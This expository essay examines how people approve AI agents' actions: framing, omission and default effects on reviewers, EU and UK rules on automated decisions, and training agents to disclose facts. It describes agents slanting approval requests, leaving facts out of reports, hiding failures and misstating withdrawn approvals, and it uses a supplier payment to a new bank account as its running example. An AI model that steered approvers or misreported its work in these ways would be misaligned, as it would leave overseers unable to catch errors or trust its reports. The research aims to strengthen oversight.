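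Researchers should measure the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate, and count the harmful actions that the filter never showed to anyone. Without that count, an agent could look safer just by asking less. Counting quick approvals wouldn't be enough, because the amount of interaction doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines how people oversee coding agents, points out that little interaction may mean only that the user specified the task well, while a long exchange may consist of automatic requests for corrections.

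The experiment would have to be large, because harmful requests must be rare enough to seem realistic. Suppose approvers accept 50% of harmful requests in mixed bundles and 40% in coherent groups. Researchers would need about 385 harmful requests in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one request in fifty is harmful, each arrangement would need more than 19,000 requests, or over 190 people reviewing a hundred each. Because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, the experiment would need even more people than that.

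The most useful study would compare an agent that chooses the number, grouping and timing of requests with a harness that follows fixed rules, using an automated check alone as a baseline. If reviewers caught more with the agent choosing, that would be a strong argument for giving it a duty to maintain review. If reviewers caught just as much under the fixed rules, developers could put those rules in the harness and wouldn't have to depend on the agent's judgement. If reviewers caught hardly anything that the automated check missed, even when requests were well timed and well grouped, it would be hard to justify asking them about routine actions at all.

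## How wording, summaries and pre-filled choices steer reviewers

Two agents could ask the finance manager to approve the same payment and get different answers because they described it differently, even if neither lied. The table compares a fair and a slanted request for the £18,600 payment across four ways of influencing her answer, using only true statements.

| Means | Fair request | Slanted request |
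|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | "This account is two days old and nobody has confirmed it by phone. Paying today would avoid a late fee." | "Paying today avoids a late fee and answers the supplier's complaint about slow payment. The account is two days old and nobody has confirmed it by phone." |
| Omission | "The invoice matches the order. The bank account is new." | "The invoice matches the order." |
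| Confident tone | "The email about the new account resembles the supplier's earlier ones, but I'm not sure it is genuine." | "The email about the new account is fully consistent with the supplier's earlier ones." |
| Preselected answer | "Pay today, or hold until someone has phoned the supplier?" Neither option is selected. | The same question, with "Pay today" selected. |

### Emphasis and omission

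The slanted request in the first row contains everything the fair one does, but an experiment that Barbara McNeil and colleagues published in 1982 suggests it could still sway a reviewer. They asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better odds of surviving five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Some people read these figures as survival rates, and 18% of them chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read them as death rates. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

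Reasonable people could choose either treatment, so wording had a lot of room to matter. A finance manager who reads that nobody has confirmed a new account has a much stronger reason to stop, wherever that sentence appears. Emphasis probably matters most if she reads only the first line. The effect of order is harder to predict, since people sometimes give most weight to what they read last. Nobody seems to have tested emphasis or order with agents' approval requests.

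Leaving facts out steers reviewers more directly. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that someone can change another person's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. But an agent can't mention everything, so the difficulty is deciding which omissions matter.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much coding agents leave out when they report on finished work. They compared the agents' final messages with logs from 5,851 real sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report reconstructed about a fifth of the log.

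The one-in-eleven figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. "I updated all twelve tests" would count as one action reported and eleven left out. Users also rarely need to hear about many of the actions, such as opening a file. Only 0.3% of the actions looked like commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a folder and its contents. More worryingly, reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions, so the amount an agent reports doesn't indicate whether something went wrong.

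### Tone and familiar dialogs

A language model can write confidently whether or not it has good grounds to. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. One estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and said its confident tone made these cases impossible to spot.

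An agent can help reviewers by admitting doubt. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. As with warnings, though, an agent would have to use such phrases selectively.

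Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) describes a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests, and button labels that made it clear the choice was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people had become used to clicking through software licence agreements, so the more a dialog resembled one, the more readily they accepted it.

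Hossain and colleagues expect approval prompts for agents to have the same problem. If they are right, an agent could get quick approval for an unusual payment by making the request look just like the previous twenty-six. But the experiment measured consent, and a lower consent rate doesn't prove that people decided better.

### Explanations that persuade without helping

An agent that explains its request, for example by saying "I matched this payment on supplier name, amount and order number," can make people too trusting. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in *Does the whole exceed its parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI than alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their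 accuracy further, but made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), mentioned earlier, linked overreliance to the effort of checking an explanation. In them, 731 people solved mazes with an AI that suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. In a hard maze, highlighting the path makes the suggestion much easier to check, because a person only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations like this reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, which people could solve almost as quickly on their own. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more money for a correct answer.

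The two sets of results are compatible, because someone who reads an explanation of why a beer review sounds positive can still judge the review themselves. The finance manager, by contrast, would have to open three records to check "matched on supplier name, amount and order number", and none of them would show her the problem. If the request displayed the old and new account numbers side by side, with the date of the change, she could see it in a few seconds.

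### How strong are preselected answers?

A default is an option that takes effect unless someone changes it. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people by default. This shows that people rarely change a default, but many of those registered may never have considered whether to donate.

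Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, after a correction to the figure they first published, and the average for defaults was 0.62. An earlier analysis of 58 studies of defaults alone, summarised in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, found an effect of 0.63 to 0.68. Defaults in those studies worked better when people took them as a recommendation, and a finance manager might well treat her agent's pre-filled answer as one.

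But researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the average of published results too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias and acknowledged that the true effect was probably smaller than their estimate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, argued that the bias was severe. Their correction reduced the average effect of nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.43. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether this group has any average effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were also sceptical of nudges in general, but named defaults as one of a few exceptions.

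Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the average is near zero, that assumption implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. The missing negative results may be unpublished or may not exist. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless with or without a correction.

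A newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses hasn't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the synthesis found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to about zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Nudges that change the structure of a choice had the largest average effect, at 0.40, but the difference from other nudges wasn't statistically reliable.

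As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of finance managers would pay the unconfirmed account if the approval form preselected neither option, and that their inclination to pay follows a bell curve. If preselecting "Pay today" shifts that curve by 0.62 standard deviations, about 25% would pay. A shift of 0.12 would raise the share to about 12%, and a shift at the top of Maier and colleagues' interval would raise it to about 20%. So the dispute is over whether the default more than doubles the unsafe approval rate or barely changes it. None of these studies tested people whose job was to check the answer, and the effect might be smaller for them.

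A default also saves effort. If "Pay today" takes one keypress but "Hold" requires opening a menu and typing a reason, the manager has an extra incentive to pay. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates an average effect of 0.67 for making an option less convenient and 0.58 for defaults, though the first figure comes from only five results and is very imprecise. Leaving both options unselected and equally easy to choose would cost the company almost nothing, so it doesn't need to wait for the dispute to end.

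### Seeing the recommendation first

Even with nothing preselected, a recommendation can influence an approver who sees it before forming her own view. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 proposed about five.

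An agent's recommendation contains some information, so it is often reasonable to be influenced by it. Mitchell and colleagues say that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own, though an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues only partly supports this.

The finance manager can't avoid the agent's view completely, because a request for approval already implies that the agent thinks the payment should go ahead. But the harness can put the facts above the recommendation and leave out scores such as "fraud risk: 2%", which give her a starting point for her own estimate.

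### Agents' accounts of their own work

Research suggests that a clear, well-organised account can reassure an agent's overseers without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser, with twelve people in each.

In the first study, people used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the price of a child's pass and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the log's statement that three items were in a shopping basket, although the browser showed two.

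The second study compared three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. But the displays came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

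For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each one to the evidence for it. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With only twelve people in the study, the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much, and the differences in speed and confidence are also uncertain.

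The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain some of this misplaced confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand based on the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A payment form with "bank details verified" already ticked, based only on the agent's report, has the same flaw.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found that five treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work when reviewing that work afterwards. One of them looked at the plan and the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the programming language it was using. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, so these habits may be more or less common elsewhere.

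An agent's final report is a poor way to check whether it followed the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports generally didn't resemble the plan more than they resembled the actual work. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report drifted towards the plan. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree in exactly the sessions where the agent did something else. The developer could find the difference in the log, but it is the longest of the three documents.

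People are even less likely to notice a problem when an attacker has taken control of the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that such an agent was deceiving them.

### When a summary becomes steering

Every summary leaves things out and puts some fact first, so an agent that writes one can't avoid influencing the approver. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid summaries. There are at least three ways to tell a helpful summary from one that steers the approver.

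The objection test is whether the approver would object if she learned why the agent had worded the request that way. It resembles a condition the philosopher Luc Bovens proposed for nudges in 2009, that people should be able to "unmask the manipulation". The finance manager wouldn't mind learning that the agent had left out thirty-nine invoice numbers to save her time, but she would object if she learned that it had left out the new account to avoid a phone call.

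Disclosing the influence doesn't necessarily remove it, though. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined results from 23 publications, mostly about defaults, and found that telling people about a nudge didn't weaken its effect. Almost all of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. A note saying "We have preselected 'Pay today' for you" might therefore satisfy the manager without making her less likely to accept the default.

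The neutral-summary test is whether a reviewer would have decided differently after reading a plain statement of the relevant facts. Researchers can measure this by giving different summaries to different people, without knowing the agent's motives. But they must decide what counts as neutral, which is easy for a form, where it means nothing is pre-selected, and harder for a paragraph.

An agent fails the purpose test if it chose its wording for the effect on the reviewer's answer. This test is close to the duty not to exploit. An agent that tries to mislead the reviewer fails it even if she isn't misled, which seems right, but applying the test requires evidence of why a model wrote what it wrote.

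The three tests often give the same result. The agent fails all of them if it hides the new account because it expects her to refuse. In each of the following cases, one test gives a different result from the other two.

| Case | Would she object to the reason? | Would a neutral summary change her decision? | Did the agent choose the wording to influence her answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of habit, the agent writes a clean summary that leaves out the new account | Yes | Yes | No |
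| The agent calls a £240 order for printer ink "routine" so that she won't read the details, which are fine | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent puts a red warning on the new account because she might overlook a plain sentence | No | Yes | Yes |

The first case passes the purpose test, yet the company could lose £18,600. A developer who relied on that test alone would miss a harmful habit that training can easily produce.

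The red warning causes the opposite problem. The agent meant it to change her decision, and it does, but by drawing her attention to a fact she needs. The neutral-summary test can allow for this if it compares her answer with the one she would give once she had read all the relevant facts and had enough time to consider them. The warning moves her towards that answer, unlike the clean summary, which moves her away from it.

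The objection test gives the most sensible answer in all three cases, but the answer depends on whose objection counts. A manager who wants to leave by five might be glad that the agent left out an awkward detail. Since the money belongs to the company, it is better to ask whether the company would object.

The ink order is the hardest case to judge because the wording did no harm. The agent still broke the duty not to exploit, and the same trick could later hide a bad payment. The revised neutral-summary test is more useful for the duty to disclose, because it catches a missing fact regardless of why the agent left it out.

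The company can also avoid some of these judgements by fixing the order of information in each request. A request could start with anything that has changed since the last payment to that supplier, then give the amount, then the agent's reasons for paying. The agent would still write the reasons, but it could no longer put the late fee above the new account.

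## What regulators count as meaningful human involvement

The finance manager's company can decide for itself how carefully she reviews a supplier payment. It has less freedom if its agent proposes to reject a job applicant, refuse a loan or close a driver's account. EU and UK data protection law treats such decisions differently depending on whether a person really took part in them, so regulators have had to explain what counts as taking part. Their explanations cover only a small share of what agents ask people to approve, but they are the closest thing in law to an official test for a rubber stamp.

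### The rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. The restriction does not apply to decisions in which a human plays a meaningful part.

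That gives organisations an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the software proposes. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

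Even a sincere human decision may not be enough if software has already largely determined the outcome. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on Schufa, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. According to a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the court held that Article 22 applies when a decision on an application depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even if a person makes the final decision.

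The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban with a duty to provide safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them put their side, have a human review the decision, and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

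UK law rarely requires anyone to deliberate before a decision. An organisation can either have a person really decide or treat the decision as automated and apply the required safeguards. It breaks the rules if it skips those safeguards just because somebody clicked "Confirm".

### The UK regulator's five criteria

The ICO published draft guidance on these automated decision-making (ADM) rules on 31 March 2026. Its central chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The table pairs each criterion with an invented example of a recruiter failing to meet it when approving an agent's proposals to reject job applicants.

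| What the reviewer should do or have | How the recruiter's approval could fall short |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The agent has already emailed the applicant |
| Be able to influence the outcome | The screen offers only a "Confirm" button |
| Have the discretion and authority to change the decision | The head of department has ordered that nobody with a low score goes through |
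| Have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks | The recruiter doesn't know that the agent ignores experience gained abroad |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | The recruiter sees the score but not the applicant's answers |

The list has no separate criterion for time, but the last criterion probably covers it indirectly, because a recruiter who spends four seconds on each applicant can hardly take account of the relevant data.

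The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Checking a sample doesn't meet this standard, because the decisions outside the sample had no human involvement. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. A clerk who only enters the data doesn't count as involved, and neither do the people who designed the system, since they finished their work long before anyone applied. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part. OpenAI's log of Codex approvals would be a poor record of this, because careful and careless answers look the same in it.

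*UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. Under the draft, organisations must make human involvement active and ensure that it comes before the decision takes effect. They should apply the five criteria in every case and keep the record. A company could therefore argue that it had met the legal requirement in some other way, but it would need to answer the point about decisions nobody looked at.

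The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account, unlike ordinary guidance.

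### Red, amber and green candidates

While the consultation was open, the ICO reported on employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants. Most believed the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who advanced.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green for a manager, who can also read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions because the manager rubber-stamps them.

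The manager had access to the answers and knew how to use them, but didn't weigh them for the red candidates. That alone meant the clicks didn't count as meaningful human involvement. The green candidates in the same batch may well have had a human decision, so human involvement can vary between decisions made by the same manager on the same dashboard.

This is stricter than contract law, under which the café owner in *L'Estrange* had to honour an order she had signed without reading. The difference makes sense because the café owner was careless with her own money, while the hiring manager was careless with someone else's job application. The finance manager's case falls somewhere between the two, since she approves spending of her employer's money.

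The ICO says it frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, but doesn't say how many decisions this affected. If the habit is common, official figures on automation are probably too low. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making, as did 10% of large ones. The ICO suggests in its impact assessment that many systems don't count as automated because they keep some human involvement. Firms may also be counting a click as involvement. In government research cited in the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67% said they did so significantly. Most employers in the recruitment report would presumably have said the same. By contrast, 37% of respondents in a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

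### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives more detail on the conditions reviewers work under. Its March 2025 draft begins with what a person might notice that an algorithm would miss. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dental appointment that day. A reviewer who is allowed to consider only the algorithm's data can't take the appointment into account, and the authority warns that the decision could then still count as solely automated.

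The draft also recognises that reviewers may find it hard to defend their judgement against an algorithm's score. An interviewer who thinks an applicant lacks leadership qualities may start to doubt this on learning that an algorithm gave the applicant's cover letter a 9. In another example, a firm that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Better software wouldn't help those reviewers, who are in much the same position as the trainee whose boss had already ordered the deletion.

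The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator calls for manageable workloads, real power to override the algorithm, and continuous monitoring of measures such as how often reviewers override it. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), adds that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. A low override rate is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, because it may only mean that the algorithm is good.

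Weeks later, the authority applied the same standard to the Dutch tax office, which had more than 100 tools for picking out cases that need extra attention. The office said a person was involved with over three quarters of them. The authority replied in the appendix to its letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), that the office still had to assess whether this involvement was meaningful. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. It also accepted that a decision doesn't always need a person, particularly if the decision has no significant effect on anyone.

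### What the Uber fine decides

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software cut off drivers' accounts. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these automated decisions, and the authority hasn't published how much of the total is for each violation.

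The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), says the Dutch authority based its finding on "the complete absence of human intervention". The decision confirms that shutting someone out of their work is a significant effect, and that automating it without a lawful basis can be very expensive. It doesn't establish how much human review would have been enough, so a company whose staff click through a hundred suspensions an hour can't tell from the Uber case whether it is breaking the law.

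Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its policies include human review. If the appeal reaches a court and the court accepts that people took part, it may have to consider whether they did more than confirm the software's choice.

Article 22 may also change before anyone settles the point. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that the proposal would let an organisation rely on automation alone even where a person could have made the decision.

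### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes it, is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

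Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but making people aware of one is a modest goal. In Skitka's flight simulator study, teaching students about the bias only partly helped.

Article 14 also concerns what people are able to do, whereas the UK draft concerns what a reviewer did in each case. The traffic-light tool might satisfy much of Article 14, since it showed the manager every candidate's answers and left the choice to a person. But the manager only glanced at the red candidates, which would still fail the ICO's test.

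The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Companies planning around Article 14 should check which date is now in force.

### Which of an agent's requests the rules cover

Running a test suite isn't a decision about a person, and paying a packaging company usually isn't either, so Article 22 doesn't require the finance manager to read row 27. The rules could apply if she approved an agent's proposal to freeze a customer's bank account on suspicion of fraud, which the ICO gives as an example of a decision that can be significant.

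The ICO also distinguishes between a system that evaluates someone and one that applies a simple rule a person has set, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts. On that reasoning, software that holds every payment to a new account only carries out the company's decision, while a model that estimates how likely each payee is to be a fraudster evaluates them. If the payee is a freelancer who needs the money for rent, holding the payment might count as a significant decision about them.

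Where the rules do apply, they conflict with much of the advice about protecting reviewers' attention. Suppose an agent screens 300 job applications and proposes 250 rejections. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each rejection would need more than eight hours to review them all. Checking 25 takes 50 minutes and may well reveal a mistake the agent makes repeatedly, but under the UK draft the other 225 rejections would be solely automated. Rejections approved through an "Approve all" button would be too, unless the recruiter had considered every applicant it covers.

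In the UK, the employer can usually resolve this by accepting that the rejections are automated. It then has to tell applicants how the agent reached its decision and provide a human review to anyone who asks for one. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), that review can't be a formality either, and the employer normally has a month to respond. If one rejected applicant in twenty asks for a review, the recruiter has about a dozen cases and can spend half an hour on each. But nobody checks the other rejections, and an applicant the agent was wrong about may not ask for a review because they are used to being rejected.

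People who want to replace most approvals with automated checks can therefore accept the UK rules fairly easily, as long as companies are open about the automation. They would have more trouble in the EU, where an employer still needs one of the three grounds in Article 22.

Decisions that an agent makes in stages are harder to classify. An agent might discard 200 applicants because of a missing qualification, rank the other 100 and ask the recruiter to approve a shortlist of five. She may study those five carefully, but she had no part in rejecting the 200. The *Schufa* ruling suggests that her approval of the shortlist may not count as meaningful involvement either if she mainly follows the agent's ranking.

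The ICO is still working on questions like this. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts thirty requests for evidence. Five concern automated decisions, including how logs can help organisations make multi-stage decisions lawfully. Others cover summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used. The answers will inform the statutory code, but the call creates no new obligations.

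### Who has to comply

All of these duties fall on organisations. The ICO says a company can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

An agent can still cause its company to break the rules. Suppose an applicant explains that a two-year gap in her CV was due to cancer treatment, and the agent tells the recruiter only that the gap exists. Even if the recruiter reads the request carefully, she hasn't considered the relevant facts. The employer therefore has a legal reason to want either an agent that passes on such explanations or an interface that shows them regardless of what the agent writes. The law doesn't require one solution over the other, as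 long as the facts reach the recruiter before she decides.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people spotting and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which, according to the research, people mostly can't do. He says the rules then help governments justify flawed systems, because a person will supposedly catch the errors, and that person can be blamed for the errors that get through.

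Green proposes that before a public body uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine that case and reject it.

Defenders of the rules can reply that without them there may be no reviewer at all. The Dutch authority found that Uber's drivers lost their income before any person looked at their case, and even an imperfect reviewer might have noticed some of the mistakes. A strict test also works against the false reassurance that worries Green. Under the ICO's approach, the employer with the traffic-light tool can't cite its manager's clicks as proof that people made the decisions. It has to change how the manager works or treat the red rejections as automated.

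That answer works well where the review is a formality, but less well where reviewers try hard and still fail. The ICO's five criteria cover the reviewer's position, training and conduct, but not whether she catches mistakes. A recruiter could read every application with full authority and proper training, and still turn down people the agent had wrongly rejected, because she saw its score first. Her decisions would probably count as human. The evidence Green demands would expose the problem, and an employer could collect it without waiting for a change in the law. The employer could add invented applicants whom the agent has wrongly rejected, and count how many its recruiters reinstate.

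## Whether agents can be trained to keep approval meaningful

An employer whose recruiters need all the relevant facts would like an agent that provides those facts without being reminded. Whether developers can train one depends largely on what the training rewards. Agents often leave out facts that a person needs, and clearer instructions help somewhat. Rewarding agents for getting approval would probably make this problem worse. Other rewards seem better in theory, but each has loopholes, and nobody seems to have tested them on approval requests.

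### Knowing without telling

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied customer service agents, which can look up orders and company rules that the customer can't see. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop's system could cancel only the whole order. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another version only asked the customer to confirm the cancellation and the reason for it. The customer said yes without knowing that the other items would be cancelled too.

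Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of disclosure. The table applies them to the £18,600 payment.

| Kind of disclosure | What the agent could tell the finance manager |
|---|---|
| Correcting a false belief | "This isn't the account you paid last month." |
| Options | "You can release the other thirty-nine payments and hold this one." |
| Constraints | "Company policy requires a phone call before we pay a new account." |
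| Consequences | "If you hold this payment, it will go out on Monday with a late fee." |
| Facts the agent looked up unasked | "Someone changed the bank details two days ago." |

The agent that kept quiet about the order had to write private notes before each step. Such notes are meant to help agents reason, but they don't guarantee that the agent tells the customer what it concluded. Across five models and three settings (a shop, an airline and a phone assistant), requiring notes lowered the success rate in ten of the fifteen combinations.

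To test whether missing facts caused failures, Li and colleagues took failed shop and airline conversations by two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They rewrote the agent's message just before the customer's decision, adding facts that the agent had disclosed in a successful run of the same task. When the agent's first change to an order or booking had been wrong, adding these facts corrected it in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when the message was made longer without them. The conversations ended well only slightly more often with the facts (20.3%) than with the extra length (19.0%), so missing facts explain some failures but far from all. The missing facts were most often constraints and corrections of false beliefs.

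Instructing the agents to disclose such facts before asking for a decision also helped. When the agents had to write notes, the instruction raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Without the notes, the gains were 2.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for DeepSeek. These are older models, and another model played the customers, so the results don't show how much better a real person would decide.

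### Fewer needless requests

Instructions can also make agents ask for approval too often. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models on invented office tasks. The models' instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one saying that approval is necessary only where the task's rules or the user's request call for it. After the change, the agents made needless approval requests in 112 of 1,920 runs, down from 278, and necessary requests in 1,015 runs, down from 1,030.

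Chu repeated the experiment on 60 new kinds of task, and the number of runs with necessary approval requests again barely changed, from 2,205 to 2,199 of 3,840. But in every task, the rules or the task request named each approval the agent needed. If the finance manager's company has never written down a rule about new bank accounts, the clearer sentence could discourage the agent from asking about row 27.

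Long-running agents also write notes to themselves when they run out of working memory, and these can misstate what a person approved. In one of Chu's tests, someone approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the agent noted only the approval. Such false permissions appeared in 0.1% of one model's notes and 1.3% of the other's. When Chu replaced them with filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu chose this comparison after seeing earlier results.

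Other research has found that some agents hide failures from the people they report to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. All eleven models sometimes hid the failure, and instructing them not to helped only a little. *DecepEval* (2026) adds that agents under pressure to report success can mislead people without inventing any facts, because someone who sees only the final report can mistake partial progress for completion.

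### The feedback loop

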